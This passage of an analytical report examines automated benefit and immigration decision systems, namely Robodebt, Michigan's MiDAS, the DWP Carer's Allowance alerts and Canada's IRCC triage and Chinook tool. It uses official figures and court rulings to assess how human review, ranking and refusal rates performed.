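| Apparent overpayment | None | A$5,850 |

She followed every rule but appears to owe A$5,850. Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. If someone on the same benefit earns nothing in one fortnight and A$400 in the next, the correct reductions are zero and A$150, but averaging gives A$50 for each. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people who need benefits don't have. The Conversation cites official 2014 statistics showing that nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and about 53 per cent had pay that varied. It also quotes a former student who worked full-time for six months before claiming a student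 benefit. The department spread those wages over the whole year, much as in the example.

Claimants could correct the figures if they still had the evidence. The department wrote to them asking about jobs they had held up to five years earlier, and it averaged their income if they didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips. Some people had moved house and never saw the letter. Under the old system, an official could get the records from the employer, but now the claimant had to find them. Parents later faced a similar demand in HMRC's Child Benefit checks, when they had to prove that they still lived in Britain.

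#### What it cost

The department raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper arguing for a public inquiry. That is an average of about A$4,000 each. The department wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

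The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for three more years. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time, and it ended in 2020, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

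The government then had to give the money back. Robodebt and its later extensions saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. That excludes the further A$475 million in compensation that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay to settle a class action.

#### Would reviewers have prevented it?

The scheme had two separate faults. The department stopped having people review most flags, and it accepted an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or follow the law on calculating income. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

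Suppose the department had put an official on every case but told each one to average income whenever payslips were missing. The official handling the woman's file would divide A$26,000 by 26 and demand the same A$5,850. The official might have plenty of time and training, but without authority to reject the formula, would be reviewing the case in name only. A fully automatic system that dropped every case that lacked fortnightly evidence would have treated claimants better, although it would have recovered far less money.

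Even officials who had to use the formula would have caught some errors. One might have phoned the employer after noticing that a claim began the week after a job ended. Another might have seen that the system had counted one employer twice because its name was spelled two ways. But officials have no time for such checks when 20,000 new cases arrive each week.

Some reviewers had the authority to reject averaging. Members of the tribunal that heard first appeals did so in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept averaging for everyone else. Holmes, quoted by Self-Employed Australia, found it disheartening that neither the tribunal nor the Ombudsman had really hindered the scheme.

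### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged wages, so it offers a partial test of what reviewers can do with a bad formula. Employers reported pay by the quarter, while people claimed unemployment benefits by the week. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job, averaging would show earnings of $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and an honest report of no earnings in week ten would look like a lie.

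The agency used its computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud based on such mismatches. Fraud is more serious than an ordinary overpayment because it implies intent, and Michigan could charge a penalty of up to four times the amount in question. Between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015, the system made many of these findings without any official taking part, in cases that went back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology. The agency's staff had plenty of other work, and a contractor's report from September 2014 found that old cases made up a third of the workload and took more effort than new ones.

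MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that period, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first rechecked the findings that the computer had made alone, and the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

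| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings rechecked | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

Involving staff appears to have halved the error rate. The second figure covers only about half of the 28,000 cases, but the gap would remain under almost any outcome for the others. The final rate would have been about 25 per cent if the agency had upheld every remaining finding, and about 73 per cent if it had reversed every one.

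It is less certain that the staff caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Staff may have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied and there was something to assess, while the computer dealt with people who never answered. A reversal also did not prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't cooperate. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

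Even so, it is remarkable that officials took part in 14,454 accusations of fraud and the agency could not stand behind nearly half of them. "Some level of staff involvement" is a vague phrase, and it could describe anything from a full investigation to a click. The reasons for the reversals are more informative:

- In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.
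- In 15 per cent, staff managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5 per cent, relevant information had arrived after the original decision and nobody had taken it into account.
- In 5 per cent, the claimant had not received any overpayment, so there could have been no fraud.

The remaining few came back from the state's hearings office. Averaging therefore accounts for about 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals. Without those, the agency would have reversed only about 13 per cent of the findings it rechecked. This is decent evidence that reviewers who follow a bad rule will mostly reproduce its errors, as Robodebt's reviewers probably would have done. The other reversals seem to have come more from a lack of time and care. A phone call would have resolved some, and in about 340 cases an official could have seen from the agency's own records that the claimant had not been overpaid.

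The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and said that only trained staff would make them. But the following May, Michigan Public (2016) quoted John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity, as saying that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". Both sides might have been describing the same process if staff were approving the computer's findings without much examination. Rechecking a few hundred findings from after August 2015, in the same way as the earlier ones, would have shown whether the new reviews were any better.

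In 2013 the state saved staff time by not having people read the files. Staff did that work later, rechecking almost 37,000 findings by May 2017, after many claimants had already paid. Among the reversed findings with staff involvement, 13 per cent led to refunds, totalling $722,093. The state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, as Bridge Michigan reports.

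### Britain's Carer's Allowance

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept its reviewers for Carer's Allowance but paid for only enough of them to examine about half the cases. The benefit goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after tax and certain expenses, up from a limit of £151 before April 2025.

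A carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole week's Carer's Allowance. Someone who earns £1 over the limit every week for a year gains £52 in wages and owes more than £4,300. The UK government's independent review, by the disability policy expert Liz Sayce, found that DWP had detected earnings-related overpayments to one in five carers who combined the benefit with paid work between 2019 and 2024. That figure excludes any overpayments DWP missed.

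#### From payday to caseworker

DWP gets its information from HMRC, which receives details of each employee's pay every payday. The path from there to a human reviewer, as the National Audit Office's *Carer’s Allowance* (2024) and Sayce describe it, has several stages:

1. A member of staff manually registers DWP's interest in a carer. Without this step, which staff sometimes missed, DWP receives no alerts about that person.
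2. The system sends an alert when the carer starts a job or when their pay, before any expenses, is above the limit. DWP received about 1.9 million alerts in 2022–23.
3. Software discards alerts that don't matter, for example because the claim has closed. That left about 386,000, which DWP grouped into 107,500 cases, one for each carer.
4. An algorithm ranks the queue three times a day. It uses only two facts: whether the alert is about a first payment or a breach of the limit, and how often the carer gets paid. How far the pay exceeds the limit makes no difference.
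5. A caseworker takes whichever case the system assigns and must finish it before getting another. The caseworker checks expenses, contacts the carer if necessary and looks back over several years of earnings.
6. If nobody examines a case within 187 days, the system deletes it. A new alert about the same carer restarts the clock.

Staff examined 50,000 cases in 2022–23 and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 (25 per cent). Most of the others needed no correction, but not all of them were false positives, because some carers had already told DWP about the change or had stopped claiming.

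Under the deletion rule, if a carer went over the limit once, the alert would probably expire and the carer would keep the money. A carer who went slightly over every month would set off a new alert each time, so the case would never expire, but it might never reach the top of the queue. Carers whose debts were growing fastest could therefore wait the longest. Sayce heard of one alert that had been in the system for more than five years. In 2023–24, DWP told over 1,000 carers that they owed between £5,001 and £10,000, and more than 300 that they owed more than £10,000, though not all of these debts came from earnings.

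#### Why DWP stopped at half

DWP had justified the system by arguing that it would save more than it cost, and had set itself an annual savings target. In 2024 the government's internal auditors found that DWP had hired enough staff to meet the target, which required examining only about half of the alerts. The National Audit Office reported that the target for 2023–24 was £23 million and that DWP estimated it had saved £36.5 million.

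But if DWP had strictly applied spend-to-save logic, it would have reviewed more cases. Each £1 spent on examining cases saved an estimated £15.71 in 2023–24. Examining a case had cost about £43 the previous year, and at that rate the 57,400 unexamined cases would have cost roughly another £2.5 million. To save the most money, DWP should have continued until the next case was likely to cost more than it saved, and it was probably far from that point. Having met its target, though, it had no particular reason to go further. It told the auditors that its funding came from the Treasury and that extra reviewers would have had to come from other parts of the department.

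Full review was also possible. DWP had the equivalent of 64 full-time staff on these cases in 2022–23. At 1,200 hours a year each, they had about an hour and a half for each case they reviewed. Reviewing the remaining cases at the same pace would have taken fewer than 100 more people in a very large department.

Sayce argued that the business case had left out the value of prompt alerts to carers, who could have been warned before they owed much. She later told MPs, in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that examining only half the alerts made sense for recovering money but was "such a narrow perspective". DWP can fairly reply that examining half still did some good. It credits the alerts with helping to cut fraud and error in the benefit from 5.2 per cent of spending in 2020 to 3.9 per cent in 2025. The charity Carers UK responded that the rate could have fallen much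 further had the government acted earlier, and estimated that DWP had overpaid carers at least £357 million since 2019 because of their earnings.

#### Did the ranking work?

Examining half the cases would do less harm if the algorithm ranked the cases most likely to reveal an overpayment first. Sayce tested this by looking at how the hit rate changed as staff examined a larger share of the list. If the ranking is good, the hit rate should fall.

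| Year | Share of cases examined | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 9% | 39% |
| 2019–20 | 39% | 38% |
| 2020–21 | 52% | 19% |
| 2021–22 | 48% | 29% |
| 2022–23 | 47% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 52% | 30% |
| 2024–25 | 76% | 29% |

Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the share of cases examined rose by almost half, but the hit rate barely moved. If the mix of cases and the quality of the reviews stayed the same, the extra cases must have had a hit rate of about 27 per cent for the overall rate to be 29 per cent. Had their hit rate been 10 per cent, the overall rate would have dropped to about 24 per cent. On those assumptions, the cases that DWP used to leave unexamined were nearly as likely to contain an overpayment as those it chose, and choosing cases at random might have worked almost as well.

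The share of cases examined quadrupled between 2018–19 and 2019–20 but the hit rate barely changed, which also counts against the ranking. The hit rate halved the following year as staff examined more cases, as would be expected if the ranking worked. But the pandemic seems a likelier cause, because it disrupted both carers' work and DWP's staffing, and the rate recovered a year later at nearly the same coverage.

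Other things could have kept the hit rate up in 2024–25. Wages were rising, so more carers may have gone over the limit, which would hide a fall caused by working further down the list. Staff may have become better at finding overpayments. Cases at the bottom of the queue may also have become more likely to involve overpayments, because carers who kept breaching the limit would stay there while one-off alerts expired. And the hit rate counts a £100 overpayment and a £10,000 one equally, so the ranking might have found the most money, as DWP wanted, even if it was poor at predicting which cases contained any overpayment. This is not very likely, since the algorithm ignored how far over the limit a carer was.

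The figures for 2023–24 also cover only nine months, because the software that recorded the work broke down, and those for 2024–25 come from internal data that DWP did not check to the standard of official statistics. It is hard to have much confidence in the ranking, though the evidence does not quite prove that it failed. DWP could have settled whether the ranking worked at any time by having staff examine a few hundred low-ranked cases in the same month as the high-ranked ones. Apparently it never did, although it used the ranking to decide which carers to leave alone.

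#### When reviewers followed the wrong guidance

Carers whose cases did reach a reviewer might still not have their fluctuating earnings averaged, although the law lets DWP do this. A carer who earns £150 one week and £230 the next averages £190, which is under the £196 limit, but if DWP judges each week separately, she loses her benefit every other week. Staff told Sayce that averaging never or almost never happened, because guidance from 2020 had narrowed the scope for it far more than the regulations did.

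Australian officials created false debts by averaging earnings when they shouldn't have. British officials also created false debts, in their case because they refused to average earnings that should have been averaged. The British reviewers had more time per case than many reviewers elsewhere and could contact the carer, but their instructions were wrong. Reviewing every alert under the same guidance would have produced more false debts as well as more correct ones.

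The government now accepts that its guidance was faulty from April 2015 to September 2025. Ministers announced in the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026) that DWP would reassess more than 200,000 cases and might reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. They set aside £75 million over three years, more than 30 times what DWP spent on examining alerts in 2023–24. DWP has already deleted the records for some older cases, so those carers will have to come forward themselves.

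#### Examining every alert

In its autumn 2024 budget, the government provided money for DWP to examine all new alerts and clear the backlog. By November 2025, the minister Stephen Timms had told MPs that DWP had cleared it after a 27 per cent increase in resources, according to Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2025). That increase would be just about enough to raise the share of alerts examined from 76 to 97 per cent, with nothing left for the backlog. DWP may have covered the rest by working more efficiently. It had been preparing to let staff handle similar alerts in batches, which the old queue did not allow.

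DWP says the backlog has gone, and Sayce repeated this to MPs. The National Audit Office is now examining whether DWP is bringing the overpayments under control. It would help to know how many alerts staff examined and how many expired or were removed by an automatic filter, since all three would shorten the queue.

DWP still plans to rank alerts. Its *Government Response* to Sayce's review mentions further funding to improve how it selects and prioritises them and to automate some of the work. When staff examine every alert promptly, a poor ranking only makes some people wait a little longer. If a future budget cuts staff, the ranking will again determine whose debts keep growing.

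For three months in 2024, DWP also contacted carers directly, sending over 3,500 text messages to those whose pay appeared to be over the limit. Nearly 2,000 replied, and DWP identified about 2,500 overpayments, according to the National Audit Office. That is a much higher success rate than caseworkers had with ordinary alerts, though DWP may have picked clearer cases for the trial. A text message costs very little and can reach a carer before the debt becomes serious.

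### Choosing Universal Credit claims with AI

DWP is now testing a more sophisticated way to choose cases on a much larger benefit, Universal Credit, which is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was trying out an AI model to identify claims for review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

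Targeted Case Reviews are not new. DWP uses them to check claims that it considers at risk of being wrong. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim may be overpaid, underpaid or fraudulent. Claimants have to supply documents such as bank statements, and those who don't respond can lose their payments. The choice of whom to review can therefore matter a great deal to someone who is ill or struggles with forms, even if an official makes every later decision properly.

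In early October, a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as sex, race and disability. The minister replied that DWP did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That is compatible with the test, because a review is not a fraud investigation, although it can lead to one. But the reply gave Spencer none of the figures he had asked for, and equivalent figures for the reviews would be just as useful.

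The minister also listed the extension of these reviews among the measures that should save £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31, along with up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff. For Carer's Allowance, by contrast, DWP employed only as many reviewers as its target required. The savings target is worrying because a model helps to meet it by finding people who are paid too much. If DWP trains the model only on past overpayments, the model will not learn to identify claimants who are paid too little, even though the reviews are supposed to find them as well.

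The Carer's Allowance figures suggest how DWP could test the model properly. Staff should review a random sample of claims alongside the ones the model selects, without knowing which are which. If 30 per cent of the model's selections contain an error and 28 per cent of the random sample do, the model adds very little. A larger gap would show that it works, and automation bias could not explain the result because the reviewers didn't know which claims the model had selected. The random sample would also show how many errors the model misses, how many claimants are owed money, and whether the model selects some groups more often than their error rates justify.

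## What has happened in immigration agencies?

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software mainly to find visa applications that look eligible for approval, so that officers can spend less time on them, whereas Britain's benefits department uses it to find claims that may be wrong. The Canadian design is less dangerous than Robodebt or Michigan's fraud system because a mistaken approval doesn't harm the applicant. The dispute in Canada is mostly about how carefully officers read the remaining applications before refusing any.

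### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

In 2017 IRCC's senior managers approved a plan to have AI generate "if-then" rules for handling the growing number of visa applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The department started with online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it updated both models and added a third for all other countries.

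Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an account by an immigration law firm, uses records released under access-to-information law to explain how IRCC built the Chinese system. Together with IRCC's own descriptions, it shows how an application moves through the process:

1. The software applies triage rules that officers wrote. IRCC's Beijing office wrote the first set, using statistics, industry trends and past cases.
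2. It then applies a second set of rules, which other software derived from officers' past decisions.
3. If the application counts as routine, the software finds the applicant eligible. An officer still checks whether the person is admissible, for example by looking for security concerns or a criminal record, and makes the final decision.
4. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess both eligibility and admissibility themselves.

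The learned rules come from a decision tree, which divides past applicants into smaller and smaller groups, using one characteristic at a time. In an invented example, it might first separate people who had visited Canada in the past ten years from those who hadn't, and then those with jobs from those without. If officers had approved 99 per cent of the previous visitors with jobs, IRCC could make it a rule that applicants in that group are automatically eligible. The rules stay fixed while the system is running, because IRCC considers software that keeps adapting by itself too hard to explain.

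*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the system by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the decision tree for its transparency but suggested trying more complex models, which IRCC declined to do because they would be harder to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months. This keeps the rules up to date, but unless IRCC excludes automatic approvals from the training data, each new version will learn partly from the previous version's decisions instead of from officers' judgement.

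The software cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC doesn't tell officers which rules the software applied or what its analysis found, and trains them not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. These precautions against automation bias are sensible, but officers have to know whether eligibility still needs assessing, so they can tell when an application wasn't routine. To test whether knowing this affects officers' decisions, IRCC could hide the automatic finding on a random sample of routine applications and mix them into the ordinary queue. This would also show how often officers would refuse someone whom the software approves.

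In 2023, IRCC launched a separate system to look for risk, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. It searches old cases for patterns linked to confirmed fraud and other problems, then scans new applications for the same patterns. A risk officer decides whether to investigate a match and passes any results to the officer handling the application. That officer should therefore see the outcome of a check instead of just a warning from the software, which gives an applicant flagged by mistake a better chance of a fair decision.

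### How much time does the triage save?

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that the system made eligibility assessment 87 per cent faster for routine files. The figure dates from February 2022 and comes from the Chinese and Indian models. It covers only one part of the work on the easiest applications, so the time saving across all visitor visas must be much smaller.

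Suppose, using invented numbers, that an application takes 10 minutes, 8 of them for eligibility, and that 40 per cent of applications are routine. If "87 per cent faster" means 87 per cent less time, a routine application now takes about 3 minutes and the average falls from 10 minutes to 7.2, which is still a large saving. Officers could use the time saved to read complex applications more carefully, as IRCC says they do, or managers could use it to process more applications with fewer people. IRCC says that its recent staff cuts have nothing to do with AI tools.

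The department also reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications since 2017. That total covers visitor visas and several temporary and permanent residence programmes, and it includes applications that the software did not approve.

### Chinook, the spreadsheet

Many Canadian arguments about automated visa decisions concern a different tool, Chinook, which immigration officers built in Microsoft Excel and began using in March 2018. It copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from IRCC's main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can see many applications on one screen. The main system was slow, especially in offices with poor internet connections, and officers lost time opening several screens for each applicant.

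*Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021) describes court evidence about how Chinook is used. Assistants can summarise an applicant's finances and travel history in the spreadsheet for the officer who will decide. Officers can set up alerts for words that suggest high or low risk. When an officer decides to refuse, a window offers a list of reasons and then generates wording for them. Chinook therefore does more than rearrange the data, although it does not score applications and IRCC is right that it isn't AI in any ordinary sense.

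Officers using Chinook saw a message that the spreadsheet did not replace reading the documents, and that they should write their own note if the standard wording didn't fit. But Chinook did not record whether an officer had opened the full file. IRCC told officers to delete the spreadsheets every day for privacy reasons. Officers copied their reasons and any risk indicators into the main system, but not their working notes.

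Abigail Ocran, a student from Ghana, received one of the refusals that brought Chinook to light. The officer doubted that the man paying for her studies was close enough to her, apparently without noticing that he was her uncle, yet also thought her family ties to Canada might keep her from leaving. Her lawyer argued that a thorough review would have caught the contradiction. She lost her case in February 2022, and IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the judge did not rule on the missing Chinook records.

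Some IRCC staff also thought that Chinook suited only certain kinds of work. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a lawyer said that the manager in charge of visa offices in the United States rejected the tool because each application there needed case-by-case review. Those offices handled unusual work, including applications from people with criminal records, so the manager may have had a good practical reason. The lawyer worried that IRCC considered applicants from countries such as India and China similar enough to process in bulk.

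### How many minutes does an officer spend?

IRCC's position is that using Chinook "does not lead to a less thorough review". The simplest way to examine this would be to compare the time officers spent on similar applications before and after 2018. The available evidence is much weaker than that:

| Date | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | IRCC study of a sample of overseas offices | 18–30% gain in efficiency |
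| 2021 | IRCC official's court evidence | Up to 35% more applications processed |
| 2023 | Academic's conference slides | Average of 11 minutes per application |
| 2026 | Immigration lawyer citing internal IRCC figures | Under 2 minutes per application |

The first figure comes from IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), which attributes part of the gain to a shorter review time for each application. *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes* (Zyfi, 2023) gives the 11-minute figure without a source or a measurement method. The figure of under 2 minutes is second-hand. The lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed attributes it to internal records in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, which doesn't say what period the records cover.

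The official figures allow a rough check on the others. If officers process 35 per cent more applications in the same number of hours, each one takes about 26 per cent less time. An 11-minute review with Chinook would then have taken about 15 minutes without it, and a 2-minute review about 2.7 minutes. So if officers do spend under 2 minutes on an application, Chinook is unlikely to be the main reason. Either they were already spending less than 3 minutes before Chinook, or something else has cut their time.

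Saving a quarter of an officer's time doesn't necessarily make a review worse, because time spent waiting for a screen to load doesn't help the applicant. But demand grew by much more than this saving could offset. According to the court evidence, overseas applications rose between 2011 and 2019 by 109 per cent for temporary residence and 222 per cent for study permits. Even with a 35 per cent productivity gain from Chinook, IRCC would have needed about 55 per cent more staff to give each temporary residence application the same attention as in 2011. For anyone worried about hurried decisions, the number of officers probably matters more than Chinook.

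### Did Chinook cause more refusals?

IRCC refused 31 per cent of study permit applications in 2016, 33 per cent in 2017, 34 per cent in 2018, 40 per cent in 2019 and 53 per cent in 2020. Ocran's lawyer put these figures to an IRCC official in court and said, "I think we all know why". On the advice of government counsel, the official did not answer when asked whether Chinook was responsible.

Chinook could plausibly have contributed to the rise in refusals. An officer doesn't need to write much when approving a permit, but must give reasons for a refusal. A tool that supplies those reasons makes refusing quicker, and officials who are short of time tend towards the quicker decision, as the American patent examiners did. The timing fits only loosely, though. The refusal rate rose by 1 point in the year Chinook arrived and by 6 points in the next, and the pandemic disrupted both applications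 and processing in 2020. *Chinook and Canadian Immigration*, by the immigration lawyers' association CILA, reports an even larger rise for India, from 34 per cent in 2018 to 57 per cent in 2020, but this also includes the pandemic year.

IRCC (2022) published the number of approvals and refusals for each country in a reply to Parliament. The refusal rates below, calculated from those numbers, show how much refusal varies by country.

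| Applicants | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas, Algeria | 31% | 37% | 43% | 58% | 56% |
| Study permits, Algeria | 76% | 79% | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| Study permits, Bangladesh | 47% | 45% | 42% | 47% | 58% |

Refusals of Algerian visitors were already rising quickly before Chinook existed, although they rose faster in 2018. The refusal rate for Algerian students stayed about the same throughout. The Bangladeshi figures fit the lawyers' suspicions best, because the refusal rate was falling until 2017 and then rose by 16 percentage points in two years. Data from two countries can't settle the question, particularly since officers could choose whether to use Chinook, but they make it hard to believe that the tool had the same large effect everywhere.

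A change in who applies can also raise the overall refusal rate without any officer becoming stricter. Study permit applications from Algeria, which have a very high refusal rate, grew from 1,457 in 2015 to 10,768 in 2019. If officers refuse 30 per cent of applicants from one group of countries and 80 per cent from another, the overall refusal rate rises from 35 to 40 per cent when the second group grows from a tenth of all applicants to a fifth.

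In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration's *Evidence* (2022), immigration lawyer Lou Janssen Dangzalan told MPs that it was not clear whether Chinook had affected acceptance rates. He suggested other possible causes of the high refusal rates in French-speaking Africa, including racism, a lack of resources and the handling of many countries' applications in Dakar. His colleague Will Tao was more critical, saying the tool allowed officers to refuse applicants by the hundreds.

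IRCC was best placed to settle the matter, but it told Parliament in January 2022 that it couldn't identify which applications officers had processed with Chinook. It may now be able to, because the notes on at least some later applications record that an officer used "Chinook 3+". The department could search for that phrase and compare the same officer's decisions on similar applications with and without the tool. The comparison would need care, because officers may prefer Chinook for simpler cases.

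The Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* reported that IRCC approved fewer than half the new study permits it had forecast for 2024. This was partly because approval rates were lower than IRCC had projected, and the department did not know why.

### What the Federal Court has decided

Applicants who believe an officer didn't read their file can ask Canada's Federal Court to review the refusal. The court has set aside some refusals that officers wrote with Chinook, but it has consistently declined to treat use of the tool as a fault in itself.

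In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit argued that AI had contributed to the decision through Chinook. The judge found that an officer had made the decision, and held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was involved. IRCC has taken this to mean that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the ruling more narrowly and argue that an applicant can still win by connecting the tool to a specific error, such as a failure to consider important evidence. Another applicant, Raja, lost later in 2023 because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused such an omission.

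Other cases from 2023 show that a court can still overturn a refusal that uses standard wording. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge accepted that officers may use boilerplate but set the decision aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the same judge found that the officer had not adequately considered a student's detailed study plan. He did not blame Chinook, but warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if the tool shows an officer only part of an application.

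The most detailed ruling is the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada. She said that her production business had halted during the pandemic and that the course would help her run a new one. The officer refused her application, saw no logical progression in her career, and asked why she would study when she had a business to maintain. The judge found the refusal unreasonable because the officer hadn't explained why this view was preferable to her evidence, and ordered a different officer to reconsider the application.

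Mehrara lost her arguments about Chinook. Her lawyers had estimated how little time the officer could have spent on her application, but the judge noted that the estimate relied on untested assumptions and that the government disputed it. He kept the usual legal presumption that an official has considered all the evidence. He also accepted that the court could see the mistake by comparing her evidence with the officer's reasons, so it didn't need the deleted spreadsheet.

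The judge wrote, however, that deleting everything each day "may not reflect best practice", especially where an application carries a risk indicator, which the applicant's did not. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary, describes what the ruling entitles applicants to know about the technology as "not much at all".

In the Federal Court's *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Ana Karen Juárez López, a Mexican logistics worker who wanted to study fitness training, relied instead on time stamps. The officer's reasons and the note about Chinook had the same one. The judge replied, correctly, that a time stamp shows when someone saved the notes, not how long the officer spent on the application. He found her explanation for changing careers vague and upheld the refusal.

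The court's approach works well when an officer writes something that clearly conflicts with the evidence, but much less well when an officer reads only the spreadsheet and picks a standard reason that happens to sound sensible. The applicant can't prove that the officer never opened the documents, because Chinook didn't track whether officers opened them and the working notes are gone. The presumption that officers considered all the evidence then protects careless officers as well as careful ones. It still has a practical purpose, since officers who had to prove they had considered every document would have far less time for other applicants.

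IRCC has recently started including officers' notes with refusal letters, according to RED FM's *Rising rejection rates shake confidence in Canada's immigration system*. Applicants should no longer have to request the notes separately, and the notes should help them correct simple mistakes in a new application. They won't help much if they contain the same standard sentence as the letter.

### What applicants make of the system

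Das and colleagues at the University of Toronto compared IRCC's official account of visitor visa triage with what applicants say online. They read the National Research Council's review and the department's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal agencies must complete for automated decision systems. They also collected 3,227 posts, written between June 2021 and September 2025, from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read and interpreted the groups about visitor visas.

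They describe three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience. The first is a gap in knowledge. IRCC can explain the model to a reviewer, but applicants don't know what officers want and try to work it out from one another's results. One user said IRCC had refused a friend a transit visa because of his finances, although he had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. The user asked, "Is this not enough?"

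The second gap concerns nationality. IRCC presents the process as the same for everyone, but applicants suspect that their passport, their travel history or the office handling their case affects the outcome. The third gap concerns the effects of waiting. The impact assessment rates the system's effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but people on Reddit wrote about job offers that might expire and parents who might miss the birth of a grandchild.

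The study usefully describes what confuses people, but its Reddit data can't show how the triage software affected anyone. Only 3 of the 42 topics were specifically about visitor visas, and they made up about 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160. People who got their visas quickly have less reason to post, and the researchers couldn't retrieve deleted posts. Applicants also didn't know how the software had sorted them. The man with the four-hour layover may have met an unreasonable officer or left out a document that his friend didn't know about.

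Das and colleagues do not present the posts as representative, but their point about waiting holds without them. If software speeds up only the routine applications, people with complicated cases gain little unless IRCC gives the time saved to the officers who handle those cases. IRCC could show whether this happens by publishing waiting times for both groups from before and after the change.

### Flagged students whom nobody investigated

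Most of the Canadian dispute is about refusals, but IRCC also has a problem with people it has already admitted. International students must stay enrolled and actively study. In 2023 and 2024 the department identified 153,324 students who might not be doing so, and the Auditor General found that it investigated very few of them:

- IRCC opened 4,057 investigations, or 2.6 per cent of the total. It had funding for about 2,000 a year.
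- It completed 3,105 of these, cancelled 915 and was still working on 37.
- Among the completed investigations, 1,401 students turned out to be studying, 50 were breaking the rules and 1,654 never replied.

At 2,000 investigations a year, IRCC would have needed about 77 years to investigate everyone on the list. The results also don't show how accurate the list was. The hit rate could be anywhere from 1.6 per cent, if every student who didn't reply was studying properly, to 55 per cent, if all of them were breaking the rules. Most investigations that ended without an answer probably took a long time, since an official from the auditor's office told paNOW that IRCC tries twice to contact a student over about six months.

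Leaving flags unexamined spared students who were studying properly from unnecessary inquiries, but it damaged the credibility of a programme that had promised stronger checks. IRCC could have learned more from the same budget by choosing a few hundred students at random and pursuing each case until it had an answer, for instance by contacting the college as well as the student.

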